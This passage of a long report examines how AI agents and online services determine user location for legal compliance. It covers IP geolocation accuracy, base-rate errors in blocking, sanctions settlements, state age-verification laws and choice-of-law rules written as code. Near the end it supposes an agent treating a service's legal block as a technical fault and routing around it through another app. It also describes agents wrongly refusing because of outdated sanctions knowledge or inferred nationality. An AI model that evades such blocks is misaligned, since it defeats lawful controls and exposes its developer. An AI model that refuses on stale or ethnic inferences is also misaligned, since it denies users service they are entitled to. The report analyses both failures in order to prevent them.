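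An agent's IP address usually belongs to a data centre rather than a home. Leung and Gasser (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested six IP geolocation databases on servers that network companies make available for checking connections. They started with 4,487 servers in 144 countries and removed those whose stated location was missing or physically impossible. For IPv4 addresses, the databases placed 56–96% of the servers in the right country, 21–85% in the right region and 16–78% in the right city.

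Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, ran a weaker test on a much larger set of addresses, including many routers. They checked whether each device could be in the country that the database gives, given how quickly it replied. On June 30, 2026, the listed country was possible for 93.6–98.7% of IPv4 addresses and 80.7–89.0% of addresses in the newer IPv6 format. A possible country can still be wrong, so these figures are upper limits on accuracy.

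All three researchers who wrote these two studies work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first for country estimates in both. Leung and Gasser also used IPinfo's delay measurements to decide which servers to keep in the test, which may have helped IPinfo. An exchange choosing a supplier therefore has reason to run its own test on customers whose location it knows.

In a similar check reported in *Proximity Features* (2026), Airbnb found about 80% agreement at city level across its traffic, and about 15% of addresses mapped to different coordinates on different days.

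| Level | Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Nabi and colleagues | Volunteers' devices and schools | Over 99% right |
| Country | Marques and Gasser | Addresses that replied to delay tests | 80.7–98.7% physically possible |
| Country | Leung and Gasser | Servers, IPv4 | 56–96% right |
| Region | Leung and Gasser | Servers, IPv4 | 21–85% right |
| City | Leung and Gasser | Servers, IPv4 | 16–78% right |
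| City | *Proximity Features* | Airbnb's traffic | About 80% agreement |

Identifying an ordinary user's country has become much easier since 2000, when the experts in the Yahoo case thought a website could identify about 70% of users in France. But applying a US gambling statute requires knowing the user's state, and the evidence on identifying a user's region is weak and concerns servers. A developer shouldn't assume that a supplier's accuracy figure for countries also applies to states.

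### When traffic leaves the network somewhere else

Some large errors occur even when the database locates the IP address correctly. A mobile operator may route a whole region's traffic through one gateway and give thousands of customers the same public address. The database then gives the gateway's location for all of them, which can be wrong for most.

When a phone is roaming, its traffic can reach the internet in a different country from the one the user is in. In 2024, *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem* examined eSIMs, the downloadable SIM cards that many travellers use. Data from the plan for Turkey reached the internet in Amsterdam, and a Polish network had issued the eSIM. A website that relied on the IP address would have placed the user in the Netherlands.

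Satellite links have the same problem, because the signal comes down at a ground station that may be far from the customer. In the test by Nabi and colleagues, two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

A VPN shows a website the IP address of the VPN company's server instead of the user's. Privacy relays also replace the user's address, but some publish geofeeds that preserve the user's general area so that local services still work. Using either tool doesn't prove that someone is trying to evade a law. Many employers require a VPN, so a developer who treats every VPN user as a resident of the strictest state will turn away employees working from home in New Jersey.

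A phone near a border can appear to switch countries even when nobody is faking its location. Iyengar and colleagues describe cases in which a device's apparent location jumped back and forth while its user stayed near the border.

### What other signals measure

A phone can use GPS to calculate its position without relying on the network, by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The result is usually accurate to within a few metres outdoors, but the signals are weak indoors, for example on a casino floor.

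There the phone can use Wi-Fi instead. It detects the identifiers of nearby routers, and a company such as Apple looks up where it last recorded them. This is often accurate to within tens of metres, but routers move. If one is sold, its recorded position may be wrong until Apple's system updates. *Buy it Now, Track Me Later* (2025) collected 159,000 router identifiers from photographs in eBay listings and found that Apple's system had at some point held a position for about 13,000 of them. Cell towers give a coarser estimate, with an error of a few hundred metres in a city to many kilometres in the desert.

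Billing addresses and identity documents can indicate where a user lives, but they don't measure where the user is. They may be the best evidence for a consumer law that depends on residence, and almost useless for Nevada's gambling statute, which depends on physical location.

| Signal | What it measures | For the New Jersey resident in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | The phone's position | Nevada |
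| Wi-Fi | Where somebody last recorded the nearby routers | Nevada, unless the routers have recently moved |
| Cell towers | The area that the towers cover | Nevada |
| IP address | Usually where traffic leaves the network | Nevada on hotel Wi-Fi, possibly another state on a mobile network |
| Billing address | Where the card issuer has the customer's records | New Jersey |
| Driving licence | The issuing state, and usually residence at the time | New Jersey |
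| Passport | Nationality | The holder's country, but no US state |

The first three locate the phone rather than the person. That usually makes no difference, but an agent can act while its user is away from the phone. The user might leave an old phone in Newark and take a new one to Las Vegas, with both still signed in to the same account.

### How licensed betting sites combine signals

Licensed sportsbooks in the United States usually compare several signals to determine where a user is. The betting app collects the phone's GPS position, nearby Wi-Fi networks and IP address, and a specialist company such as GeoComply checks whether these agree. The company also looks for software that can falsify a position or let someone operate the device from elsewhere.

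Many states rely on GLI-33, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. It requires each position to include a confidence radius, and the whole circle must lie inside the permitted area. If a customer is 300 metres inside the state line and the radius is 500 metres, the sportsbook must reject the bet. The standard also calls for a new location check before a bet if 30 minutes have passed since the last check. These rules cause some overblocking at the border but reduce underblocking.

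Such checks plausibly work much better than an IP address alone, since a user would have to fake several signals at once, but there is little independent evidence. Researchers can download a location database and test it, but they can't easily do the same with a private system inside a licensed betting app, and the advertised success rates come from the vendors themselves. Some participants at the Internet Architecture Board's workshop thought that IP geolocation was becoming less useful for legal compliance because it is inaccurate and easy to get around. The workshop report cites a paper on this by GeoComply, which sells the alternative. Nevada's test purchases exposed a weak IP check, but they didn't measure how often a stronger one fails.

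### Why an accurate test can block mostly the wrong people

Suppose an exchange has 1,000,000 sessions, each from a different person, and 1% of those people are in Nevada, which is about the state's share of the US population. The exchange's location test correctly flags 95% of the people in Nevada and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In Nevada | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
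| Served | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The exchange blocks 9,500 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so 51% of the people it blocks are outside Nevada. The 1% error rate sounds small, but it applies to a group 99 times as large. If b is the share of sessions in the restricted state, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

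share of blocks that are correct = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

With the same test, the figure rises from 49% to 91% if the restricted state has 10% of the sessions, and falls to about 9% if it has 0.1%. A small state therefore needs a more precise test than a large one.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. This test is right for 98.96% of sessions, but an exchange that blocked nobody would be right for 99% and would let all 10,000 people in Nevada trade.

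A second check can greatly reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose the exchange asks the 19,400 flagged users for their phone's position, and this correctly places 99% of the people who are in Nevada and wrongly places 2% of the others there. The exchange then blocks 9,405 people correctly and 198 wrongly, so 98% of its blocks are right. More than 980,000 users never have to share a position. However, 595 people in Nevada get through, up from 500 with the first test alone. To catch the 500 whom the first test missed, the exchange would have to check everyone.

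This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second IP database adds almost nothing if it copied the same faulty geofeed as the first. Errors also cluster. Nabi and colleagues traced wrong countries to particular address ranges, so the same household may be among the 9,900 every time it logs in.

### Where an agent appears to be

The agent in the football example ran its browser in Virginia, which is realistic. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer in the cloud, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions, and keeps running after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone. Amazon's cloud division also rents out browsers for agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026), these are available in fourteen regions. The American regions are in Virginia,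 Ohio and Oregon, and none is in Nevada or New Jersey. Companies can also route the traffic through their own proxy server, in which case a website receives the proxy's address.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, compared agents by having them visit test websites. Agents that ran on the researchers' own machines used the local IP address. ChatGPT's cloud agent always connected from a data-centre network in the European Union. The researchers were in France, so its IP address happened to indicate the right continent, but it belonged to the network rather than to them.

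Hosted browsers can cause far more location errors than the error rates in the earlier calculation imply. Suppose 20% of sessions in Nevada, and the same share elsewhere, now come through hosted browsers, and the exchange's database correctly locates the servers that run them.

| Hosted browsers | Blocked correctly | Missed in Nevada | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 |
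| 20% of sessions, servers in Virginia | 7,600 | 2,400 | 7,920 |
| 20% of sessions, servers in Nevada | 9,600 | 400 | 205,920 |

With the servers in Virginia, the test misses nearly five times as many people in Nevada. If the hosting company moved the servers to Nevada, the exchange would wrongly block more than 200,000 people, even though no user had moved. A better database wouldn't help, because the current one already locates the servers correctly.

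Checking several location signals doesn't by itself establish where a cloud browser's user is, because the browser has no GPS receiver and is designed to be operated remotely. A betting site's check would probably reject the browser for the same reasons it rejects a customer who is hiding their location.

Parts of one agent may also run in different places. *Nexus* (2026) tested a system in which the program that directs the agent could run on a local router or in a cloud data centre. In both cases the language model ran remotely, while the agent read a file on a computer and opened the settings of an Android phone. If such an agent starts three sub-agents to compare prices, each may connect from a different state. The developer should attach the user's location to the task and pass it to every sub-agent, so that none of them uses its own server's address instead.

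An agent often has only the location somebody has given it. ChatGPT can infer an approximate location from the user's IP address, or use the device's position if the user shares it, and OpenAI warns that a VPN may affect the estimate. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have to supply the location themselves. *Record Class AnthropicWebSearchTool.UserLocation*, a documentation page for the popular programming framework Spring, likewise shows that Anthropic's search tool has optional fields for city, region, country and time zone. The model can't check these against the user's phone unless the developer gives it a way to.

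A missing location is riskier when software replaces it with a guess. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA when using*, a developer reported that when web search was switched on without a location, the model received a statement that its user was in "an estimated location of United States". A reply called this expected and advised developers to set the location explicitly. OpenAI's *Web search*, the documentation for a newer interface, specifies that search receives no location if the developer leaves the field out. This is a much better default for a jurisdictional constraint, because an agent that receives no location can ask the user for one, while an agent that receives a guess as fact will apply American law to a user in Lyon.

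Location information can also be out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that users in supported countries are sometimes told they are in an unsupported one, for example after returning from a trip. An agent's record of a location should include the time and the source, such as "Nevada, phone GPS, 14:05" or "New Jersey, billing address, 2024". The agent can then use the GPS reading for gambling law and the billing address for laws that depend on residence, and discard the GPS reading once the user has had time to leave Nevada.

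OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask for confirmation in the chat before a payment. That would be a good time to check the user's location again, since the user is probably holding their phone. The new check would also cover a user who places an order in Newark and flies to Las Vegas while the agent waits three days for a lower price.

### Signed proof of location or identity

The exchange still has to trust the agent's report of that reading. Several proposals at the Internet Architecture Board's workshop would replace this trust with a signed credential. The user's phone would prove its position to a trusted service, which would sign a short statement, such as "in Nevada at 14:05", and bind it to that user. The agent could send the statement with the order, and the exchange would check the signature and the time, so the location of the agent's server would no longer matter.

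A signature proves who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the phone's reading was correct or that the user was with the phone. The credential also has to expire quickly. One that lasts a day is convenient for an agent working overnight, but a user can cross several states in that time.

How much privacy users lose depends on the design. The trusted service's operator learns where the user is each time the service issues a credential, and may also learn which website requested it. Iyengar and colleagues warn that demand for explicit signals could lead people to share more exact coordinates than they do now. A credential that names only the state would avoid giving those coordinates to the exchange, and a gambling site needs no more detail than that. Under one of the workshop's proposals, browsers would send only a city or region, with a signature where a service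 needs proof.

Identity credentials are further along, but they don't show where a user is. According to OpenAI, websites can already verify signatures showing that a request comes from ChatGPT's cloud browser, but these identify the agent, not the user's location. China has built a national system that links each agent to a verified person. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain that the Ministry of Public Security holds the person's identity and the State Information Center holds the link to the agent, so neither alone can name the person behind an agent. Several of the researchers work for bodies that run the system, and they concede that a state able to compel both agencies can still identify the person. Such a credential could help a court find out who placed a bet, but not whether that person was in Macau or Shanghai at the time.

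Getting a signature recognised is the harder problem, because it is useful only to someone who accepts the signer. EU countries have agreed to recognise one another's digital identity wallets, but that agreement doesn't bind an American exchange. He et al. predict that the agent economy will split along borders between jurisdictions that don't trust each other's safeguards. Even US states differ on which identity documents they accept. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 states with active age-verification laws, of which 16 specifically accept traditional identity documents and 13 accept digital ones.

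In disputed territory such as Crimea, a Russian service and a Ukrainian one could sign the names of different countries for the same phone.

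## What goes wrong when location stands in for law

A service can have perfect location data and still get the law wrong. It may locate a phone exactly but apply a rule that doesn't cover the phone's owner, or it may match coordinates in Crimea to the wrong country. Each cause of error needs a different fix, and a better location database fixes only one of them.

| What goes wrong | Example | What repairs it |
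|---|---|---|
| The service has the wrong place | A phone in Alabama appears to be in Mississippi | Better evidence of location |
| The place is right, but its legal effect is not what the service assumes | A student in Canada loses an account over a link to Iran | A more exact rule and a way to appeal |
| The service has evidence of location and ignores it | A company logs Iranian IP addresses only for security | Using those records in the legal check |
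| Two states claim the place | A customer in Crimea gives "Russia" as their country | A finer map than country codes |
| The service leaves instead of complying | A therapy chatbot shuts out Illinois | A cheaper way to comply, or a narrower law |
| The law blames the service for users who hide | A site answers for visitors behind VPNs | A clear standard for how hard the site must try |
| The refusal is itself unlawful | An Austrian shop turns away a buyer for living in France | Serving the buyer |

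### Phones that appeared to be in Mississippi

A Mississippi law, HB 1126, requires social media sites to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court let the law take effect while a challenge continued. Bluesky, a small social network, responded by blocking Mississippi IP addresses. It announced the block on August 22 in *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025).

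The block also caught people outside the state whose mobile carriers routed traffic through servers in Mississippi. Slashdot's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Over Age Verification Law* relayed their complaints, along with a reply from Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, that the company was working on an update to its location detection. The block also missed some people in the state. Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults* reports that Nic Nichols, a Mississippi user, said the app worked on mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, probably because the carrier's traffic left its network in another state. Routing can therefore cause both overblocking and underblocking, and a stricter IP check would fix neither.

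On December 8 Bluesky reopened to adults in Mississippi, who can prove their age with a credit card, a photo ID or part of a social security number. It had also introduced this policy in Australia, according to Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025). The change makes location errors less harmful. An adult in Alabama whose phone appears to be in Mississippi can now use the app after passing an age check.

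TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, had the opposite problem. For nearly a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade through it despite US sanctions, because neither of its two geoblocking tools was working. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), other software that the company had used since 2018 caused one tool to check the IP address of that software's own American server instead of the customer's. In 2021 an employee switched off the other tool to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. In March 2026 the company agreed to pay $1,110,661 over 481 apparent violations, according to OFAC (2026), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

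If a location check always receives the address of an American server, it blocks nobody, so no customer complains. TradeStation could have found the fault by connecting from an address in a blocked country and seeing whether the tool refused. The developer of an agent with a cloud browser should run the same test.

### What Slack and GitHub inferred from a link to Iran

In December 2018 the workplace messaging service Slack changed how it used location data to comply with US sanctions, and wrongly deactivated some accounts. Users in Canada and Belgium were among those who complained, according to Associated Press' *Slack* (2018). 9to5Mac's *Slack deactivating accounts with Iran links over government regulations* described an Iranian doctoral student in Canada who lost an account despite having no colleagues in Iran on Slack.

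In *An apology and an update* (2018), Slack wrote that it relied mainly on IP addresses and held no information about nationality or ethnicity. It didn't explain the individual mistakes, but a case like the student's could have happened if Slack had accurately recorded an old login from Tehran and wrongly inferred that the user still lived there. Slack then changed its policy to block people while they were in a sanctioned country but keep their accounts, so that they could log in again after leaving.

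GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, had similar trouble in July 2019. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said sanctions had forced it to restrict private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, as quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts*. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, by IASGE researchers who study how scholars use such platforms, reports that affected users had little or no warning and no chance to back up their work. One software engineer said he lost access even though he lived and worked in Finland, and had to appeal with a government photo ID. GitHub soon let people make their private repositories public, but this was little help to those with confidential code. GitLab, a competitor, had given its users time to move their data before similar restrictions began.

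By September, GitHub had said in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that it restricted people by location or residence rather than nationality, and that restricted accounts would show a link to an appeal form. An appeal can correct a mistaken location, but it could not help Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old developer. Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) reported that he would have had to prove he did not live in Crimea, where he had lived all his life.

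Iranian developers regained access because the legal position changed. GitHub announced in January 2021 that it had obtained a US government licence to offer them all its services (*Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). Under its current rules, GitHub also makes its cloud services generally available in Cuba, but offers only limited free services in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, and none in North Korea. A different list of places applies to software that customers run on their own servers, so a developer's table of permitted places also needs a column for the product.

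### Companies that had the location and did not use it

BitGo, which provides digital currency wallets, recorded its customers' IP addresses to protect their accounts. It did not use the addresses to find customers in sanctioned places, according to Kelley Drye's *Recent OFAC Settlement Highlights Need to Consider IP Address Geolocation Data*. OFAC concluded that BitGo had reason to know where these customers were.

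Poloniex, a digital currency exchange, had both identity records and IP data, but it screened new customers and not existing ones, according to the law firm Orrick (2023). As a result, it processed 65,942 transactions for 232 customers, most of them apparently in Crimea. After another company bought the exchange in 2018, it froze accounts until their owners had proved their identity, closed those that listed Crimea and created a "Crimea IP blacklist", according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

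ShapeShift, another exchange, had no sanctions compliance programme. In 2025 it agreed to pay $750,000 over 17,183 apparent violations involving users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). OFAC treated the IP data as showing that the company knew, or should have known, where those users were. ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland, but DLA Piper notes that OFAC applied US sanctions because its headquarters and most of the staff who ran it were in Denver. A developer that incorporates abroad to settle which law applies could likewise be held to the law of the place it is run from.

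A developer can't avoid the problem by collecting less data, because every connection comes with an IP address. An AI agent may also have the user's calendar, hotel bookings and photographs. None of these settlements concerned an agent, but their reasoning easily extends to one. If an agent has booked a Las Vegas hotel for tonight and then places a bet using the user's New Jersey billing address, a regulator can argue that the developer had reason to know the user wasn't in New Jersey.

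### Crimea under two country names

CoinList, a digital currency exchange in San Francisco, asked new customers for their country of residence and, in a separate field, their address. Its screening passed 89 customers who gave addresses in Crimea, nearly all of whom had chosen "Russia" as their country. The company processed 989 transactions for them and agreed to pay $1,207,830, according to OFAC (2023).

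These customers may well have answered honestly, since Russia governs Crimea and issues residents' documents. But US sanctions treat Crimea as an occupied region of Ukraine with its own embargo. CoinList now rejects any residential address in a Crimean city, whichever country the applicant names. This is a good fix because it depends only on the city, so the software can apply it without settling whose territory Crimea is.

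Country codes cannot express the rule. A filter that allows both "RU" and "UA" lets Crimea through, and one that blocks "UA" also blocks Kyiv. But the international standard for regional codes has separate entries for Crimea and the city of Sevastopol, so a regional filter can block them.

Donetsk and Luhansk are harder because the US embargo that began in February 2022 covers the territory of two self-declared republics, while the regional codes cover whole provinces. Ukraine's government controlled large parts of those provinces at the time. The EU's restrictions also cover the parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia provinces outside that government's control. A company under both sets of sanctions therefore needs a separate map for each, and both maps need dates because the line moves with the fighting.

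### Leaving Mississippi and Illinois

Bluesky blocked access in Mississippi rather than comply with the state's law, citing the cost of building age checks and consent procedures, fines of up to $10,000 per user, and the unresolved court case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written that the law was probably unconstitutional, though he agreed to let it take effect. In February 2026, NetChoice, the trade association challenging the law, still listed the state's appeal as undecided.

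Other services chose different limits. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reports that Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, stopped people under 18 in Mississippi from opening accounts, while the online journal Dreamwidth announced a block on the whole state. Dreamwidth has explained that its network provider does the blocking and that it can't afford its own location database, so it can't treat users differently by state. Groups.io, which hosts discussion groups, chose a narrower block, according to its *Update for Mississippi residents (HB1126)*. It closed its website, app and API to Mississippi addresses but left email running because the statute excludes email.

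Representative Fabian Nelson, who helped write the law, defended it by arguing that companies doing business in Mississippi should obey its laws. EFF (2025) called the withdrawals censorship and blamed the statute for them. It also reported that Bluesky had agreed to age checks in South Dakota and Wyoming, which suggests that the details of a law matter. Bluesky objected in particular to Mississippi's requirement that it identify and track which users were children.

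AI companies have withdrawn services too. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI, though licensed professionals may still use it for support tasks such as keeping records. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Ash's makers withdrew their therapy chatbot from the state, while some other companies kept their wellness apps available and waited for clearer rules. Ash's makers complained that the law didn't restrict general-purpose chatbots. The complaint has some merit, because a person in Chicago who wants to discuss a panic attack can still use a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy. Withdrawing a service protects the company from fines but doesn't necessarily make users safer.

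### Who answers for a user behind a VPN

Four of the six Mississippi users whom the Mississippi Free Press interviewed had used a VPN to get around Bluesky's block. Some legislators want to hold websites responsible for such evasion. A 2026 Utah law on pornography sites treats anyone physically in Utah as visiting from there, even if a VPN hides their location. It also bars these sites from telling people how to use a VPN to avoid age checks. Wisconsin legislators considered going further by requiring sites to block VPN connections, but dropped that clause from their bill.

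Utah's rule conflicts with the Court of Justice of the European Union's approach in the Anne Frank case, where a geoblock could be enough even though users can bypass it with a VPN. A site can't reliably tell which VPN users are in Utah. It can check the age of every VPN user, check the age of every user worldwide, or risk a penalty. The first two options impose Utah's rule on people in places that never adopted it.

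The ban on giving instructions is easier to defend, because a company controls what its staff tell customers. Support staff at Exodus, a maker of digital wallets, repeatedly recommended VPNs to geoblocked customers. DLA Piper reports that OFAC counted this advice among 12 egregious instances. An agent that responds to a refusal by suggesting that the user connect through another state could expose its developer in the same way, although this is an inference from a case about human staff.

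### When refusing a customer is unlawful

Refusing is usually the safe choice when a law only forbids things, but the EU's Geo-blocking Regulation, which has applied since December 2018, makes some refusals unlawful. A trader may not use people's nationality or place of residence as a reason to block them from its website or redirect them to another version without their consent. It must also sell to customers from other member states on the same terms as local ones in three situations: when it delivers goods to a place it already serves, supplies online services such as web hosting, or provides a service at its own premises, such as a hotel room.

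Suppose a user in Lyon tells an agent to buy a chair from an Austrian shop that delivers only within Austria. The shop needn't ship the chair to France, but it must accept the order if the user arranges to collect it in Vienna. If the shop's own sales agent refuses because French consumer law "may apply", the refusal is probably unlawful. The regulation reduces the shop's risk by providing that compliance alone does not count as directing business at the customer's country.

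A trader may still block access where EU law or a member state's law requires it, if it tells the customer why. The regulation doesn't cover gambling, financial services, healthcare or transport, so it wouldn't help anyone buy the football contract. Traders may also refuse to sell downloads of copyrighted works, such as e-books, across borders.

The regulation's ban on using nationality matters more for AI agents than it did for older software. Slack could answer the accusation of ethnic bias by saying it had no information about ethnicity. An agent reads its user's messages, so it may know that someone writes in Persian, has an Iranian name and studied in Tehran. Persian is also an official language of Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and many Persian speakers live in Los Angeles. If the agent infers from these details that sanctions apply, it repeats Slack's error with weaker evidence, and the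 user may never learn why it refused. Nationality can still be relevant where a law names it, and US sanctions cover certain listed individuals wherever they live, so the agent should check for those facts directly.

### When an imperfect block is good enough

Defenders of geoblocking can fairly reply that laws rarely demand perfection. Mississippi's statute requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify age. Groups.io admits that its block is "not perfect" and asks members to respect it anyway. In the CoinList settlement, OFAC recommended a "risk-based approach", meaning stronger controls where violations are more likely, and gave the company credit because violations were a very small share of its transactions. CoinList agreed to pay about $1,200 per violation, when the maximum was nearly $331,000 per violation, or about $327 million in total.

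A block can also reduce harm without stopping everyone. The six people interviewed in Mississippi cared enough about Bluesky to talk to a reporter, and less committed users might not bother with a VPN. An IP check that stops half of the casual bettors in Nevada prevents some losses, even if determined bettors get through.

The settlements only weakly support the idea that better controls lead to lower penalties. CoinList screened its customers and still agreed to pay about 96% of the value of the transactions at issue, although OFAC suspended part of the sum. ShapeShift had no compliance programme and paid about 6%. The comparison is rough because OFAC also weighs other circumstances, such as a company's finances, but a developer shouldn't assume that a partial block will reduce a penalty by a predictable amount.

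The reply also does nothing for people the law never covered, such as the engineer in Finland, who gained nothing from GitHub's compliance with sanctions on Iran. Regulators mostly penalize underblocking, so a developer has to measure overblocking separately and give people a quick way to correct it.

### Failures that AI agents add

Agents inherit all of these problems and make four others more likely. The evidence for those four comes mainly from ordinary online services.

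| Failure | Closest documented case | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| An act affects someone in a third place | Exchanges that dealt with customers in Crimea | Inferred |
| The user crosses a border during a task | Slack's and GitHub's rules for travellers | Inferred |
| The agent relies on an old location | ChatGPT users told that they were in an unsupported country after a trip | Observed for a chatbot, inferred for purchases and other acts |
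| Another agent acts from elsewhere | TradeStation's check of its software's server | Researchers have observed agents connecting from other countries, but the resulting breach of law is inferred |

Suppose a user in Denver asks an agent to hire an illustrator for $200, and the agent picks the one with the best portfolio, who is in Yalta, Crimea. The user and the agent's server are in the United States, so a constraint based on the user's location would allow the payment, even though it probably breaches US sanctions on Crimea. A person who had exchanged a few messages with the illustrator might have noticed where they were, but an agent comparing 300 portfolios on price and quality has no reason to check unless the developer makes it check the location of everyone it pays or sends something to.

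Border crossings complicate tasks that use several services. A designer in Berlin might set an agent to work on a website for two weeks, using GitHub, an American design tool and an American payment company, and then fly to Tehran to see family. GitHub has a licence for Iran, but the other two may not. If the agent runs in Frankfurt, its connections to all three come from Germany. Slack's repair is a good model here. The agent can pause the steps that the trip affects, keep the unfinished work, and resume when the designer leaves Iran.

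Kraken, a digital currency exchange, relied on an early check of its customers and later agreed to pay more than $362,000 over 826 transactions with people who had IP addresses in Iran. JD Supra's *Restraining the Kraken* concludes that a company's duties continue after it first vets a customer. An agent that has stored "lives in Tehran" from a conversation in 2024 could wrongly refuse someone who has since moved to Toronto, and one that has stored "lives in Toronto" could wrongly serve someone who has since moved to Tehran.

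An agent's knowledge of the law can be just as outdated. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States lifted its comprehensive sanctions on Syria in 2025, so a model trained on earlier data may refuse to pay a supplier in Damascus because of sanctions that have ended. The agent would still have to check whether the supplier is on the list of sanctioned people and companies before paying.

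Delegation hides the user's location, and it can also let an agent get around a refusal. Bluesky's block in Mississippi covered only its own app, and some users there got in through other apps on the same network. An agent could find such an app in seconds if it treated the block as a technical fault.

Groups.io may send blocked visitors the status code 451, which means "Unavailable For Legal Reasons" and which software can read. The code shows that the service believes a law applies, though the service may be wrong, as Bluesky was about people whose carriers routed them through Mississippi. A developer could write the constraint to allow for both:

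> If a service refuses a request for legal reasons, the agent must report the refusal and must not try to get around it by sending the request through another agent, app or location. If the service has the user's location wrong, the agent may offer evidence of the correct one.

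## Whether choice-of-law rules can be written as code or learned by models

A jurisdictional constraint written in English still needs software to apply it to a particular order. Programmers can write the choice-of-law rules as code, which gives the same answer every time and shows each step. A developer can instead use a language model, which handles untidy facts better but can write a fluent answer that applies the wrong country's law. Legal logicians have been writing choice-of-law rules as code since about 2010. Tests of language models are newer, and most measure something slightly different from the ability to apply these rules.

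### Legal systems as modules

*Logical Models for Private International Law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2024) describes a model that Giovanni Sartor and Phan Minh Dung published in 2011. The model represents each country's law as a set of modules, separate collections of rules that a program can query.

Suppose a British company supplies software to an Italian customer under a contract that names no governing law. The customer doesn't pay, and the company sues in Bologna for €20,000, the sum that the contract fixes for a breach. The program makes four queries:

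1. The Italian module on jurisdiction confirms that Italian courts may hear the case, because the customer is based in Italy.
2. The module on competence confirms that Bologna is the right court, because it covers the customer's address.
3. The module on choice of law passes the question to a European module, which selects English law because the supplier's main office is in England.
4. The module of English contract law, in a simplified form, returns the answer that the customer owes the full €20,000.

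An Italian rule would have let the judge reduce an excessive sum, but the program does not use it. English and Italian law disagree about the case, but the program produces no contradiction because it uses only one of them.

The design also makes updates easier, since a programmer can change one state's module without altering the others. In *Arg-tuProlog*, Calegari, Contissa and colleagues present a software tool that reasons this way with the rules and interpretations of several legal systems.

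Rotolo and Sartor doubt that modules can keep legal systems entirely apart. An Italian judge who applies American law must still respect the Italian constitution, and American courts that use interest analysis accept that two laws can genuinely conflict. Gambling law needs a bigger change to the design. Several states' statutes can apply at once, so an agent's program would have to query every relevant module and keep all the answers.

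### Interpreting another country's rules

A court that has selected foreign law still has to interpret it. Malerba, Rotolo and Governatori (2016), in *Interpretation Across Legal Systems*, model this with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. Their simplest example is an Italian statute that punishes anyone who causes the death of a "man". Under one rule the word has its literal meaning, an adult male, but under a stronger rule it means any person, because the constitution guarantees equality between the sexes. Under the model, the statute therefore covers the killing of a woman.

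Their main example is a real case in which a woman from Cameroon asked an Italian court to declare that an Italian man was her daughter's father. Under Italian choice-of-law rules, Cameroon's civil code applied, which gave her two years to sue after the man stopped living with her or contributing to the child's support. Her deadline therefore depends on whether occasional payments count as support. If only regular support counts, the two years start earlier and she may be too late.

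In Rotolo and Sartor's version of the case, the literal reading preferred in Cameroon's legal system includes occasional payments, while the equivalent word in Italian law means regular support. The program uses a meta-rule, a rule that produces other rules, to import the stricter Italian reading and rank it above the literal one. But Rotolo and Sartor chose that ranking. Italian courts are supposed to apply foreign law as the foreign court would, so another programmer could reasonably have ranked Cameroon's reading higher and given the mother more time.

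### The football contract in defeasible rules

The same technique can represent the dispute over Kalshi's sports contracts:

> Rule A: If the user is in a state that forbids unlicensed sports betting, and the exchange has no licence there, the order is unlawful.
>
> Rule B: If the contract is a swap on a federally registered exchange, state gambling law does not make the order unlawful.
>
> Rule C: If the Ninth Circuit's ruling covers the user's state, the contract does not count as a swap.
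>
> Rule B defeats Rule A.

For a user in Newark, Rules A and B both apply and B overrides A, so the program allows the order, in line with the Third Circuit. For a user in Las Vegas, Rule C removes the condition that B needs, so the program refuses the order under Rule A.

Now suppose the user is in Richmond, Virginia, where no appeals court had ruled by early November 2026. Rule C doesn't apply there, so B defeats A and the program allows the order. It does so only because the programmer entered "the contract is a swap" as a fact, and the courts disagree about whether it is one.

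Dung and Sartor's model handles this better by storing each competing interpretation in its own module. The program can then reason "credulously", reporting every conclusion that at least one interpretation supports, or "sceptically", withholding conclusions that conflict. For the Richmond order, credulous reasoning returns both "unlawful", on the Ninth Circuit's interpretation, and "lawful", on the Third's, while sceptical reasoning returns no answer.

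Dung and Sartor prefer credulous reasoning here because a court will eventually adopt one interpretation and nobody knows which. Credulous reasoning is also safer for an agent, since poorly written software could treat the absence of a conclusion as the absence of a prohibition.

### Labels, loops and open standards

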